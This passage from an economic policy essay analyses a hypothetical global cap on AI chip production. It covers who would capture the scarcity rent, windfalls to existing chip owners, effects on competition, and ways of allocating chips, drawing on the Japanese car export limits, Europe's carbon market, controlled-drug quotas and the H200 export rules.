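Suppose that of the $30,000 profit on each chip before the cap, the designer earns $24,000, TSMC $3,000 and the memory maker $3,000. At an elasticity of one, the cap raises the price by $40,000. If only the firms that hold the quotas can raise their prices, yearly profits look like this:

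| Rule | Designers | TSMC | Memory makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $480 billion | $60 billion | $60 billion |
| Quota on finished chips, held by designers | $640 billion | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Quota on wafers, held by TSMC | $240 billion | $430 billion | $30 billion |
| Quota on memory, held by memory makers | $240 billion | $30 billion | $430 billion |

The chain as a whole earns $700 billion under each of the three quotas, but every firm without a quota loses half its profit. Designers could therefore support one version of the cap and oppose another that allowed the same number of chips.

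In practice, bargaining would make these results less clear-cut. TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, so a designer that held quotas would still need its wafers, and TSMC could demand a share of the rent. Memory makers would be in a weaker position. The three large ones would have idle production lines and would probably undercut each other, although they could switch some lines back to ordinary memory. If TSMC held the quotas, designers would bid against each other for wafers. A designer whose chips were worth more than its rivals' would only have to outbid the next-highest bidder, and could keep the rest of the extra value.

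Packaging would bring in little extra profit unless the quota applied to packaging, because packaging lines, too, would stand partly idle. TSMC already runs the packaging process used for nearly every major AI chip. Cloud companies that paid the full market price for new chips would earn only an ordinary return on them, though they would gain on the chips they already owned.

Each producing country has a reason to prefer a quota that favors its own firms. A quota on wafers would enrich Taiwan, and one on memory would enrich South Korea. The United States, where most leading designers are based, would gain most from a quota on finished chips. The proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues to divide national quotas among manufacturers could easily leave out designers that own no factories. But the firms that inspectors monitor need not be the ones that collect the extra profit. A treaty could have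 inspectors count wafers at TSMC and still require TSMC to collect a permit for each wafer from a designer, or from whoever bought the permit at a state auction.

### Why Nvidia might charge less than the market would bear

If designers held the quotas but charged $60,000 for chips worth $80,000, their customers would receive $200 billion of the $400 billion in added rent each year. Cloud companies that rent chips out by the month could raise their prices and keep the money. Those with long leases at fixed prices would pass it on to the AI developers leasing the chips.

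Something like this seems to have happened in 2026, when the rental price of the B200 tripled while Nvidia's margin barely moved. Nvidia hasn't explained in detail why it didn't charge more, but several motives are plausible. A higher price would encourage Google and Amazon to use more of the chips they design themselves. Very high prices could also attract antitrust cases or a special tax. A company that expects to sell far more chips in later years also has reason to keep its customers solvent and loyal.

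The last motive would be weaker under a lasting cap, because Nvidia could not sell many more chips in later years even if its customers stayed loyal. Its prices would therefore probably move toward the market level over time. Customers' own chips would also be less of a threat if they counted against the same cap.

When a seller charges less than the market price, the customers it chooses to supply get the difference. Nvidia divides its data-center sales between the largest cloud companies and a second group made up of smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses. Revenue from the second group rose by 195 percent in a year to $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. The group's share of data-center sales rose from about 31 to 44 percent. That may simply reflect demand, but most of these customers,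 unlike Google and Amazon, don't design rival chips. Under a cap, Nvidia could choose which customers received billions of dollars in rent.

### What happened when Japan limited its car exports

The best-studied comparison is the limit on Japanese car exports to the United States. Japanese carmakers had gained market share throughout the 1970s, and American carmakers asked for protection. In 1981 Japan agreed to a "voluntary" limit of 1.68 million cars a year. The limit rose to 1.85 million in 1984 and 2.3 million in 1985, where it stayed for the rest of the decade (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2007). Japan's trade ministry divided the quota among the carmakers, roughly by existing market share. The United States received no tariff revenue from the limit, so any rent went to the companies that held the quotas.

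Measuring that rent is hard because car prices also changed for other reasons. Feenstra (1988), in *Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos*, compared Japanese cars with Japanese compact trucks, which faced a 25 percent tariff but no quota. The cars clearly became better equipped, while the evidence for trucks was mixed. He estimated that the limit cost the United States more than $1,000 per imported car in 1983 and 1984.

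The quota shifted sales toward better cars because a premium of $1,100 adds 20 percent to the price of a $5,500 car but only 10 percent to that of an $11,000 car, which makes expensive models relatively cheaper. The cars' average price rose from $5,150 in 1980 to $8,050 in 1985. Macmillan's textbook chart *Prices of Japanese Car Imports* attributes $1,650 of that $2,900 increase to better quality and $1,100 to quota rent. *Measuring the Welfare Effect of Quality Change* found that buyers valued the added features less than pre-quota prices for such features would suggest. A cap on the number of chips would likewise reward makers for building larger, more powerful ones.

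Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995), in *Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles*, took a different approach. They used 2,217 observations of car models sold between 1971 and 1990 to estimate how buyers trade off price against features such as size and power. From this they worked out what each maker would have charged without the limit. They then asked how large a tax on each Japanese car would have produced the prices that buyers actually paid. Rysman (2009), in *Structural Econometrics in Industrial Organization*, lecture slides that reprint the published results, shows how this implied tax changed:

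| Years | Implied tax per Japanese car |
|---|---|
| 1981–1983 | about zero |
| 1984–1985 | roughly $400, not clearly different from zero |
| 1986 | $675 |
| 1987–1990 | between about $1,060 and $1,560 |

The early result differs from Feenstra's. Berry and colleagues argue that high interest rates and a recession had already cut demand for cars, so Japan might not have sold many more without the limit. Makers may also have kept shipping cars at lower prices to protect their future quotas, which followed market share.

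The later figures are puzzling too. Japanese imports slightly exceeded the limit in 1986, but by 1990 they were almost 600,000 cars below it, and a limit that isn't reached shouldn't raise prices much. The yen rose sharply after 1985, yet the model showed almost no effect of exchange rates on costs, which surprised its authors. Some of the supposed quota effect may therefore come from the stronger yen. Japanese makers also began making cars in the United States, outside the limit. Levinsohn (1997) notes in *Carwars* that Honda was making more than 150,000 cars a year in Ohio by 1985, and Toyota, Mazda and Mitsubishi soon followed with American plants.

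The studies agree more on who gained than on when or how much. Ries (1993), in *Windfall Profits and Vertical Relationships*, examined the share prices of seven Japanese carmakers and 69 of their suppliers. Share prices reflect expected profits, so an unusual jump on news of a limit suggests that investors expect a company to gain. Ries found that the limits raised the carmakers' profits, while among suppliers only large ones and makers of specialized parts seem to have shared the gain. TSMC and SK Hynix are both large and specialized, so they would probably gain something from a quota held by designers, while a company that assembles servers probably would not.

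de Melo and Tarr, in *Vers under Imperfect Competition and Foreign Direct Investment*, simulated the limit and put its cost to the United States at about $10 billion. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favors free trade, cites a calculation from their work that $8 billion of this was rent for Japanese producers in 1984. Spread over the roughly two million cars imported that year, that would be about $4,000 each, several times what the price studies find. The total is probably too high, but the conclusion that most of the cost to buyers became income for Japanese carmakers fits Ries's result.

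Rysman sums up the finding by saying that the limit produced the outcome of a cartel, and Feenstra's review also finds indirect evidence that quotas made carmakers compete less. A global cap on chips would create a larger rent than the limit on Japanese cars did, because buyers would have fewer alternatives, whereas American, European and Korean carmakers could sell more when Japanese cars became expensive. But Japanese carmakers probably had more to gain from a forced cut than Nvidia does, because they competed harder to begin with.

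### Why chipmakers might still oppose a cap

Chipmakers could reply that one year's profit is beside the point, since investors value them for growth. Suppose again that demand at the old price grows by 40 percent a year while the cap stays at 10 million chips. The chain's yearly profits, in billions of dollars, would be:

| Year | No cap | Cap, elasticity 1 | Cap, elasticity 4/3 | Cap, elasticity 2 |
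|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 700 | 573 | 466 |
| 2 | 840 | 1,020 | 766 | 569 |
| 3 | 1,176 | 1,468 | 1,014 | 692 |
| 4 | 1,646 | 2,095 | 1,334 | 837 |

At an elasticity of one, makers lose no growth, because the price rises as fast as sales would have. At 4/3, a small first-year loss grows to 19 percent by the fourth year, and at two, makers end up with about half the profit they would have had. The objection is therefore stronger the more buyers respond to price. The fourth-year profit in the elasticity-one column depends on a backstop price above $220,000.

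Investors would also worry that governments that had capped output could later lower the cap, sell the quotas or tax the profits. If a cap suddenly halved output, Nvidia could also owe suppliers money for wafers and memory that it was not allowed to turn into chips. Its commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer, and the new total exceeds a year of operating profit at Nvidia's current rate.

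Suppliers have the clearest reason to object. If the quotas went to designers, TSMC and the memory makers would sell half as much for AI chips, probably at lower prices, after investing heavily in new factories. Nam reports that SK Hynix has long-term agreements with 14 major customers for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. The company expects the memory shortage to last through 2030, but a cap on finished chips could end it almost at once. ASML, which sells the machines for new factories, would gain little from any of the quotas.

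Sastry and colleagues may therefore be right to expect powerful opposition, even if they are wrong that designers' profits would fall. Free quotas could win some designers over. Godek argues that governments hand out import quotas instead of auctioning them because the foreign producers who receive the rent stop fighting the restriction. Ries's method offers a way to check whether the same would happen with chips. If governments announced a cap and its quota rules, the share prices of Nvidia, TSMC, SK Hynix and ASML would soon show which of them investors expected to gain, although fear of stricter rules later would also affect those prices.

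## Dealing with the windfall to those who already own chips

The added rent of $400 billion a year in the running example includes only chips sold after the cap begins. Chips already in data centers would also become more valuable, because a company that can't get a new chip will pay more to use an old one. Their owners would receive this windfall without doing anything to earn it.

Suppose the chips in use when the cap begins are worth as much as 25 million new ones, compared with 20 million in the earlier rent example. At $40,000 per new chip, they are worth $1 trillion. If the price of a new chip doubles to $80,000 and old chips double in value too, their owners gain $1 trillion. This equals two and a half years of added rent on new chips, but owners would gain it almost at once.

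Old chips might rise in value somewhat less than new ones. In the earlier example, rents average nearly twice their uncapped level over four years but only about 1.5 times over the first two, so a chip with two years of life left would rise in value by about half. If such chips made up half the value of the stock, the total gain would be closer to $750 billion. But owners would probably run old chips for longer under a cap, which would raise that figure.

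### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Most of the gain would go to five American companies. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. They would therefore receive $710 billion of the $1 trillion. Google held about a quarter of the world's capacity, mostly in chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies held just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or computing they rent abroad. Google would gain about $250 billion and all Chinese companies about $50 billion. This gap could make China less willing to sign a treaty.

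These shares are only a rough guide to market value, because Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by peak speed. This measure leaves out the extra memory that makes an H200 much more expensive to rent than an H100.

The companies that use the most computing for advanced AI often do not own it. The next table combines ownership estimates with usage figures from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

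| Company | H100-equivalents owned, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents used for its own AI development and services |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 1.6 million |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 1.0 million |
| OpenAI | very few | 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | very few | 1.2 million |
| SpaceX (formerly xAI) | most of what it uses | 0.6 million |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 percent of the 16 million that were probably running at the time. Much of the rest served smaller AI developers, cloud customers and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Google's and Meta's users. The figures for the developers' use are uncertain, and Google's AI lab may have used anything from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

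### The case that a cap would protect established companies

A newcomer that wanted a million chips under the cap would have to pay $80 billion. An established company that bought the same chips a year earlier paid $40 billion. If that difference let the established company charge less for its AI services, few newcomers could compete.

Concentration in AI is a concern even without a cap. The economists Korinek and Vipra argue that economies of scale and scope may concentrate the market further. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* points out that three companies, each trying to dominate AI, control about two thirds of the world's cloud computing. A cap would add a legal limit on how many chips anyone else could buy.

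The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why an established company might welcome a cap on chip production. A company can profit by raising the price of something its competitors need, even if its own costs rise too, as long as the price of what it sells rises by more than its average cost. Unlike a price war, this strategy doesn't require the company to lose money first.

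Suppose an AI company owns 90 percent of the chips it uses and rents the rest, while its rivals rent all of theirs. In the earlier example, the yearly rent for a chip, before running costs, rose from $16,000 to about $21,300 in the first year of the cap. The rivals pay $5,300 more per chip, but the company's average spending per chip rises by only $530. If the price of AI services rises enough to cover the rivals' extra cost, the company earns an extra $4,770 per chip, so it would have good reason to lobby for the cap.

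### Why cheap old chips may not keep newcomers out

But the company would earn that $4,770 as an owner of chips, as would a pension fund that rented out the same chips. The company could rent out each chip it uses itself for $21,300. If its AI service earns less than that per chip, it would make more by closing the service and renting the chips to a rival. So the old purchase price gives the company no reason to undercut a newcomer.

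SpaceX made a choice of this kind in 2026 when it agreed to rent a whole data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another to its competitor Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, Epoch AI reported in May.

Owners might still refuse to rent to rivals. When chips are scarce, an owner loses little by turning away a competitor, because another tenant will pay nearly the same. The competitor suffers only if most other owners refuse too. So far Google has rented chips to both OpenAI and Anthropic, although its own lab competes with them. It might be less willing under a cap, because rivals it turned away could get fewer new chips instead.

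A cap would also make it easier for an established company to keep a newcomer out by buying up chips. Suppose the established company earns $10 billion a year with the market to itself, and each company would earn $4 billion if they shared it. The newcomer would pay up to $4 billion a year extra for the chips it needs, while the established company would pay up to $6 billion to stop it from getting them. This would rarely work without a cap, because chipmakers could produce more chips, but it might work under one, at least in a market so specialized that a newcomer needed particular chips.

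Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that technology companies can use their data centers as security for loans. A rise in chip prices would therefore also let owners borrow more, while a newcomer without chips would have to raise twice as much money and would have less to offer lenders.

Long leases would shift part of the windfall from owners to tenants. A company that had leased a million chips at a fixed $16,000 a year would save about $5.3 billion in the first year of the cap, and more as rents climbed. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their computing, could gain a lot until their leases ended. Some cloud companies would recover part of the windfall through other contract terms. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* describes an early deal in which OpenAI got Microsoft's computing at a fraction of its cost but promised billions of dollars in cloud spending and a share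 of its future revenue.

Fast-growing companies would need far more chips than they already had. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, so to repeat that growth it would need three more chips for every one it already used. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together used a fifth of the stock in the example, or 5 million chips, and both wanted to quadruple their capacity. They would need 15 million more, but makers could sell only 10 million worldwide. Both companies would have to pay high prices for new chips and outbid other users for old ones. A company that owned many chips and grew slowly would be much better protected from high prices.

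Old chips also wear out, though this would matter less under a cap. If none failed, the 25 million chips in use when the cap began would make up 38 percent of all chips after four years, compared with 15 percent if output had kept growing with demand. If a fifth of the remaining old chips failed each year, their share would be about 20 percent with the cap and 7 percent without it.

A cap would almost certainly make chip owners richer, but it is less clear whether it would protect them from competition. The risk of such protection is greatest with companies such as Google, which own large numbers of chips, rent many of them out and also sell their own AI services.

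### Four remedies and their faults

Governments could limit how many chips each company may hold and count existing chips against that limit. Companies with large stocks could then buy few new chips or none, and might sell older ones to newcomers to make room. But it would be hard to decide whose limit a chip should count against. Google's chips serve its own lab, its other products and thousands of cloud customers, so a limit on Google would also restrict those customers. Counting chips by user would avoid that, but users change constantly. Companies could also divide ownership among partners, as Meta is doing with investors in its Hyperion data center. The limit would also leave owners with the whole windfall on the chips they kept.

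Governments could charge chip owners an annual levy on the rise in rent. At $5,300 a chip, a levy on 25 million chips would raise about $133 billion in the first year. The levy couldn't reduce the number of chips already made, but it could lead owners to switch some off. Under a flat levy, a chip that earned only $4,000 a year after running costs would not be worth keeping, so the charge would have to vary with what each type of chip could earn. Owners with fixed-price leases would pay for a gain that had gone to their tenants, unless the law let them pass the levy on. Owners would also have a reason to hide chips from inspectors. Even a levy that worked perfectly would not lower rents for newcomers.

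Suppose governments set aside 2 million of the 10 million new chips for newcomers and sold them at the old price of $40,000. This would give the newcomers a gift worth $80 billion a year. Established companies would set up new firms to claim the chips, or buy them from real newcomers. A ban on resale would limit this, but it would also leave chips with companies that turned out to have little use for them. It would also be hard to define a newcomer. If it meant a company that owns few chips, OpenAI and Anthropic would easily qualify, although Epoch AI estimates that they were the largest and third-largest users of chips among the five leading developers.

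**Requiring access for outside users.** Brookings argues for nondiscriminatory access to the inputs AI companies need. Under a cap, this could mean requiring cloud companies to rent chips to their rivals on the same terms as to other customers. This would directly address the risk that owners refuse to supply competitors. But a company could claim it needed most of its chips itself, and regulators would struggle to judge whether that was true. Forcing rental prices below the market level as well would add the usual problems of a price limit.

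A different access rule would cover the use of finished AI models. According to Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, the AI Futures Project suggested in August 2026 that American developers might have to use a minimum share of their computing, say 70 percent, to serve outside customers. Another 25 percent or so would go to safety research that outsiders could inspect. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, so the 70 percent rule alone would cut its research share to at most 30 percent. Customers would probably get cheaper and better service, but a company that wanted to train a competing model would still need its own chips.

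A rule against refusing to deal with rivals would help competition most, while a levy would recover the most of the windfall. A government could use both. It would need to count existing chips as of a date before the negotiations became public, or companies would rush to buy at the old price.

### Plan A's forecast of ten competing companies

The AI Futures Project's Plan A aims to spread power across more companies and countries, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Its forecast for 2035, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, is about ten AI companies in three to six countries, each with at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. All five developers in the table above met that threshold at the end of 2025, but all five are American. Chinese companies together owned only about 1 million H100-equivalents, enough for at most two of them to reach a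 quarter of OpenAI's total.

The forecast depends on how Plan A would divide computing power and knowledge. In Hamamoto's summary, the United States would get 35 percent of the world's computing power, China 20 percent and other countries 45 percent, with most of that last share going to nuclear powers and countries with data centers or chip factories. *A short summary of AI 2040* explains that developers would have to publish their algorithms but not their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company with enough chips could then build a comparable model, and a common limit on what models may do would stop the leader from getting further ahead.

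Governments might adopt only part of this. Alexander worries that they could ban the release of weights, which would concentrate power, without requiring companies to publish their algorithms. A commenter on *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* argues that whoever carried out the plan would rationally choose a version that kept the power for themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that a group of several governments would still be far better than a single dictator. The plan gives only a 3 to 15 percent chance that anything like it will happen.

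Plan A also assumes that the world's stock of chips grows enormously. Hamamoto's figures imply about 280 million H100-equivalents when the plan begins and 60 billion by 2034. The original chips would then provide less than half a percent of the world's computing, so it would hardly matter who had owned them. Under the example cap, however, the chips in use at the start would remain important for years, and ten companies of similar size would be likely only if governments directed chips to them.

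## Choosing how to share out a limited number of chips

A cap limits chip production, but governments still need a rule for who gets the chips. That rule determines who collects the scarcity rent and how much buyers spend competing for chips.

### Four buyers and two chips

Suppose four buyers want one chip each, but only two chips are available. An AI developer would pay up to $160,000, a cloud company $100,000, a drug company $80,000 and a university $60,000. All four would buy at the old price of $40,000, so demand is twice supply, as in the running example.

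If the two highest bidders win, the price settles at $80,000, where the drug company drops out. The rent is then $40,000 per chip, or $80,000 in total.

| Method | Who gets the chips | What the chips are worth to them | Who gets the rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| State auction of permits | AI developer, cloud company | $260,000 | The state |
| Free quotas by past purchases, no resale | Cloud company, university | $160,000 | The two quota holders, in cheap chips |
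| The same quotas, with resale | AI developer, cloud company | $260,000 | Cloud company and university |
| Queue at $40,000 | AI developer, cloud company | $260,000 | Nobody, because waiting costs $80,000 |
| Maker's choice at $40,000 | Cloud company, drug company | $180,000 | The two favored customers |
| Price ceiling of $40,000, with a reseller first in line | AI developer, cloud company | $260,000 | The reseller |
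| Officials' judgment of need | Drug company, university | $140,000 | The two chosen buyers |

For the free quotas, we assume that only the cloud company and the university bought a chip last year. The maker avoids selling to the AI developer because the developer designs rival chips, and the officials favor medical and academic research. In the queue, waiting costs every buyer the same, so the line grows until waiting costs $40,000 and the drug company gives up.

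A price ceiling doesn't determine who gets a chip. If the seller drew lots among the four buyers and nobody could resell, the chips would be worth $200,000 on average to the winners.

Resale moves the chips to the buyers who will pay most, whoever had them first. With a free quota, the university can buy a chip for $40,000 that it values at $60,000, a gain of $20,000. If it may sell the quota, the AI developer will pay $40,000 for it, so the university gains more by selling. Resale therefore corrects a poor first allocation, but it also prevents officials from directing a chip to the university if they wanted it to have one. It also attracts people who have no use for chips and apply only to sell their quotas.

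Willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as on how useful the chip would be. A university's research may benefit many people who will never pay for it. Still, choosing the drug company and the university costs the other buyers $120,000 more than it gives these two, so officials would need to believe that the public benefit is at least that large. They could instead hold an auction and give the university a grant of slightly more than $40,000, enough for it to outbid the cloud company. Taxpayers could then see what the decision cost.

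### Auctions, and how a rich buyer could corner one

In the simplest auction, each bidder states how many permits it wants and at what price. The state accepts the highest bids until the permits run out, and every winner pays the highest rejected bid. This wastes little, because bidders pay the state instead of spending time and money on queuing or lobbying.

An auction would not stop a rich company from buying up chips to keep them from a rival. Suppose the AI developer would earn an extra $150,000 if its competitor, the cloud company, had no chip. If the developer buys one chip, it pays $80,000 for something worth $160,000 and gains $80,000. If it buys both, it must outbid the cloud company and pay $100,000 for each, but it gains $110,000 even if it never uses the second chip, so it would buy both.

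Cornering the whole market would be expensive. In the running example, 10 million permits would cost at least $400 billion, more than half of what the five biggest American buyers together planned to invest in 2026. A company could more easily corner a single auction or the permits for one type of chip.

Governments can hold smaller auctions more often, make unused permits expire, and limit the share that one bidder may buy. A limit works only if officials know who is bidding. The US Treasury allowed no bidder more than 35 percent of the bonds in an auction. In 1991 the investment bank Salomon Brothers admitted evading this limit by bidding in its customers' names without their permission. A chip buyer could evade a limit by bidding through subsidiaries or friendly cloud companies.

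### Free quotas and the windfalls in Europe's carbon market

Grandfathering is popular with established companies because it gives them the rent. Governments have often used it for pollution permits, and also for refrigerant quotas. It requires little new information and wins over opponents, but newcomers have to pay for what their older competitors received free.

Giving quotas away for free does not keep prices down. The European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005, limited emissions from power stations and factories and at first gave away nearly all the permits, mostly based on past emissions. A power company that burned coal used up permits it could have sold, so it counted their market value as a cost and charged customers for it. *CO2 Cost Pass-Through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector* (Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen, 2006) estimated that German and Dutch power companies passed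 on 60 to 100 percent of that value.

In a 2008 study for the environmental group WWF, the consultancy Point Carbon forecast that power companies in five countries would gain between €23 billion and €71 billion over the next five years. Permit prices then fell in the recession, so the actual gain was probably smaller. Investors saw the permits as valuable. In April 2006 the permit price collapsed after companies turned out to have more permits than they needed. *Profiting from Regulation* (Bushnell, Chyong and Mansur, 2013) studied 552 European stocks around that date and found that shares in carbon-intensive industries fell, even though polluting had just become cheaper. Since 2013, most European power companies have had to buy their permits at auction.

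Chip designers given free quotas would behave like the power companies. They would charge about $80,000 per chip, the same as if they had paid for the quotas, and keep the $400 billion a year that an auction would have raised.

The choice of base year matters too. If governments announced that quotas would be based on next year's purchases, every buyer would stock up that year. Updating the base each year would make the stockpiling permanent. A buyer who expected each chip bought this year to bring a free quota worth $40,000 next year would pay almost $40,000 extra for each one.

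### Queues, price ceilings and favored customers

During the graphics-card shortage of 2020 to 2022, list prices stayed below what buyers would pay, so resellers and shops charged more. In September 2020 Nvidia launched the RTX 3080, a card for video games, at $699. Stores sold out within minutes, partly to resellers using automated programs, and cards soon appeared on eBay for well over $1,000. By May 2021, according to the German website 3DCenter, shops in Germany and Austria were charging about three times the list price for Nvidia's newest cards. Demand was high because people stuck at home in the pandemic wanted to play games, and cryptocurrency miners could earn money with the same cards.

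The list price, though not set by law, worked like a price ceiling that covered only the first sale. Much of the scarcity rent went to resellers and shops. The graphics card maker EVGA set up a waiting list, and the retailer Newegg held lotteries in which winners often had to buy other parts with the card, which in effect raised its price.

Nvidia also tried to steer cards to gamers. In 2021 it began selling cards that ran at about half speed when mining Ethereum, then the main cryptocurrency mined on graphics cards. Within weeks it accidentally released software that removed the limit from the first such model, and by 2022 miners had found ways around the limit on the others. Rules about how a product is used are hard to enforce when the forbidden use is more profitable. The shortage ended in 2022 as cryptocurrency prices fell, and in September Ethereum stopped using graphics cards.

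AI chips have relatively few, large buyers, so makers can choose their customers directly. If Nvidia delivers first to buyers whose sites and funding are ready, as it says it does, buyers will compete by finishing data centers early. Keeping a finished building empty while waiting for chips is then equivalent to standing in a queue.

A maker can also use its discretion for political reasons. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia imposed a 51 percent non-Chinese quota on cloud companies abroad that rent out its chips. Favored customers might also keep the chips for their own use. Tencent's president said in November 2025 that when AI chips are scarce, the company puts its own use ahead of renting them out, according to Hawkins and King in *US considers capping Nvidia H200 chips at 75,000 per Chinese customer*.

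### Production quotas for controlled drugs

Al Ramiah and colleagues cite, among other precedents, the US Drug Enforcement Administration's yearly quotas, which limit drug output according to need. The agency estimates how much of each substance the country needs for medicine, research, exports and stocks, sets a national total and divides it among manufacturers, who can't trade their shares.

In October 2022 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a shortage of Adderall, an amphetamine used to treat attention disorders. Prescriptions had been rising, and one large manufacturer had production delays. In August 2023 the FDA and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which sets production quotas, wrote that amphetamine makers had sold only about 70 percent of their quota in 2022 and could have made about a billion more doses. The national total was probably not the main problem,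 but a company that wanted to make more could not buy another company's unused quota. The DEA later raised the quota for a related drug, lisdexamfetamine, by about 24 percent.

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares Plan A's chip rules to the regulation of controlled drugs. Factories and customers register, submit to inspections and prove that they can prevent theft. Alexander, a psychiatrist, admits that the drug rules cause a lot of paperwork and "occasional crippling shortages", but argues that they add little to prices. His example is Xanax, which costs $14 for a month's supply.

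The comparison works for registration and inspections. It doesn't show that a production cap would be cheap, because DEA production quotas cover only drugs in the two strictest legal categories, and Xanax is in a looser one. Adderall does have a quota, but its shortage led to empty pharmacy shelves more than high prices, whereas chips sold at market prices would still be available to anyone who could afford them.

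The DEA can judge the need for drugs partly from the prescriptions doctors write for individual patients. A chip authority would find need harder to judge, because an AI company can always find a use for another million chips. Applicants would exaggerate their needs, hire consultants and lobby officials, and the officials would have to compare a hospital's plans with a search company's.

### Quotas for countries and companies

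The Biden administration tried to ration AI chips among countries with the AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025. The rule would have let 18 close allies buy freely and kept advanced chips from China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Most other countries would each have had a quota of about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027, or twice that if their governments signed a security agreement with Washington.

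The basic quota was the same for India as for Luxembourg, which gave Luxembourg about 2,000 times as many chips per person. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count toward the quota, so large buyers had a reason to divide their purchases among several companies. Big American cloud companies could apply to build data centers that did not count toward the quotas, as long as no more than 7 percent of their AI computing was in any one country with a quota. A company in a country that had used up its quota would probably have rented computing from them, and the scarcity rent would have gone to American firms. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

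Another approach is to give one group of buyers priority. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other embargoed countries. The Senate included it in a defense bill in October 2025, but Congress dropped it from the final version in December. Supporters wanted to stop exports from lengthening American waiting lists. Nvidia argued that the bill addressed a problem that didn't exist and would restrict competition worldwide.

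Under a binding cap the problem would exist, since every chip that goes to one buyer is unavailable to another. If priority extended to all foreign sales, its effect would depend on the price. Suppose American buyers want 14 million of the 20 million chips demanded at $40,000, and their demand has an elasticity of one. If they only have the right to match a foreign offer, the price is still $80,000 and little changes. If makers must satisfy all American demand before exporting anything, Americans buy all 10 million chips at $56,000 each. Other countries would get none, so they would have no reason to join such a treaty.

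The rule that has governed exports of Nvidia's H200 to China since January 15, 2026 still gives American buyers priority. That rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Exporters must certify that the sales will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from American customers. Shipments of each product to China may not exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States.

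CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) estimated that the export rule would allow China up to 850,000 H200s, or the equivalent of almost 900,000 if qualifying AMD chips are included. Because the H200 competes with newer chips for factory capacity, CNAS doubted that any exporter could honestly certify that American buyers would lose nothing. The rule also ignores delays to buyers in allied countries.

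The rule contains no formula for dividing the chips among Chinese companies. In March, Hawkins and King reported that officials were discussing a ceiling of 75,000 chips per company, less than half of what Alibaba and ByteDance each wanted. The officials had also set an overall limit of a million chips. But a few large companies had made most of the requests, so under the ceiling they could have bought only a few hundred thousand chips in total.

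Reports disagree on whether the ceiling took effect. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* put each license at up to 75,000 chips in May, while James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) put it at up to 100,000. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) cites congressional committee figures that show approvals of 75,000 chips for Alibaba and 150,000 for Tencent. So if there was a ceiling of 75,000, officials did not apply it to everyone.

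Company ceilings also give firms a reason to buy through front companies. CNAS says Huawei probably used another firm, Sophgo, to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC that it could not lawfully buy itself.

The committee's figures show that applications are a poor guide to need. Companies asked to ship more than 3.4 million chips in the six months to May, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000. Asking for more takes little effort, since the bureau estimates that its standard electronic application takes about 30 minutes, although the certifications take longer. Early in the year, most of the requests were for data centers outside China, which the administration then ruled out. Officials also faced criticism for the approvals, because more than 30 percent of the chips were for companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military.

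China's government then rationed the chips a second time to protect domestic chipmakers. In July, the Straits Times reported that companies had to state how many they wanted and why, and that the total might stay below 200,000 (*China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, 2026). By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China, according to AsiaOne (*Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia said that month that it had stopped shipping H200s to China and had no plans to resume, although the American rule remained in force.

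At late November's rental price of $6.88 an hour, 600,000 H200s could earn about $100 million a day if their owners could rent out that many without pushing the price down. Two governments had each limited the same chips for their own reasons, and a buyer with permission from only one could not sell that permission to someone who could use it. A global cap with separate production and import quotas could leave chips idle in the same way.

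### A proposal for tradable AI allowances

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) is the most explicit proposal to trade rights to AI computing. It would limit the electricity that large AI companies use each year to run finished models, without limiting training or chip production. The proposal is meant to reduce emissions and let small, efficient companies earn money by selling allowances they don't need. A government worried about dangerous AI development would probably limit training first.

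Companies would receive their allowances free, according to a benchmark:

*allowances = computations used × benchmark electricity per computation × adjustment factor*

A company that needs less electricity than the benchmark has allowances left to sell or save, and a less efficient one must buy more. Bornstein and Bedi reject auctions because they fear that companies would move to countries without the scheme. A global cap would mostly remove this reason for giving allowances away for free.

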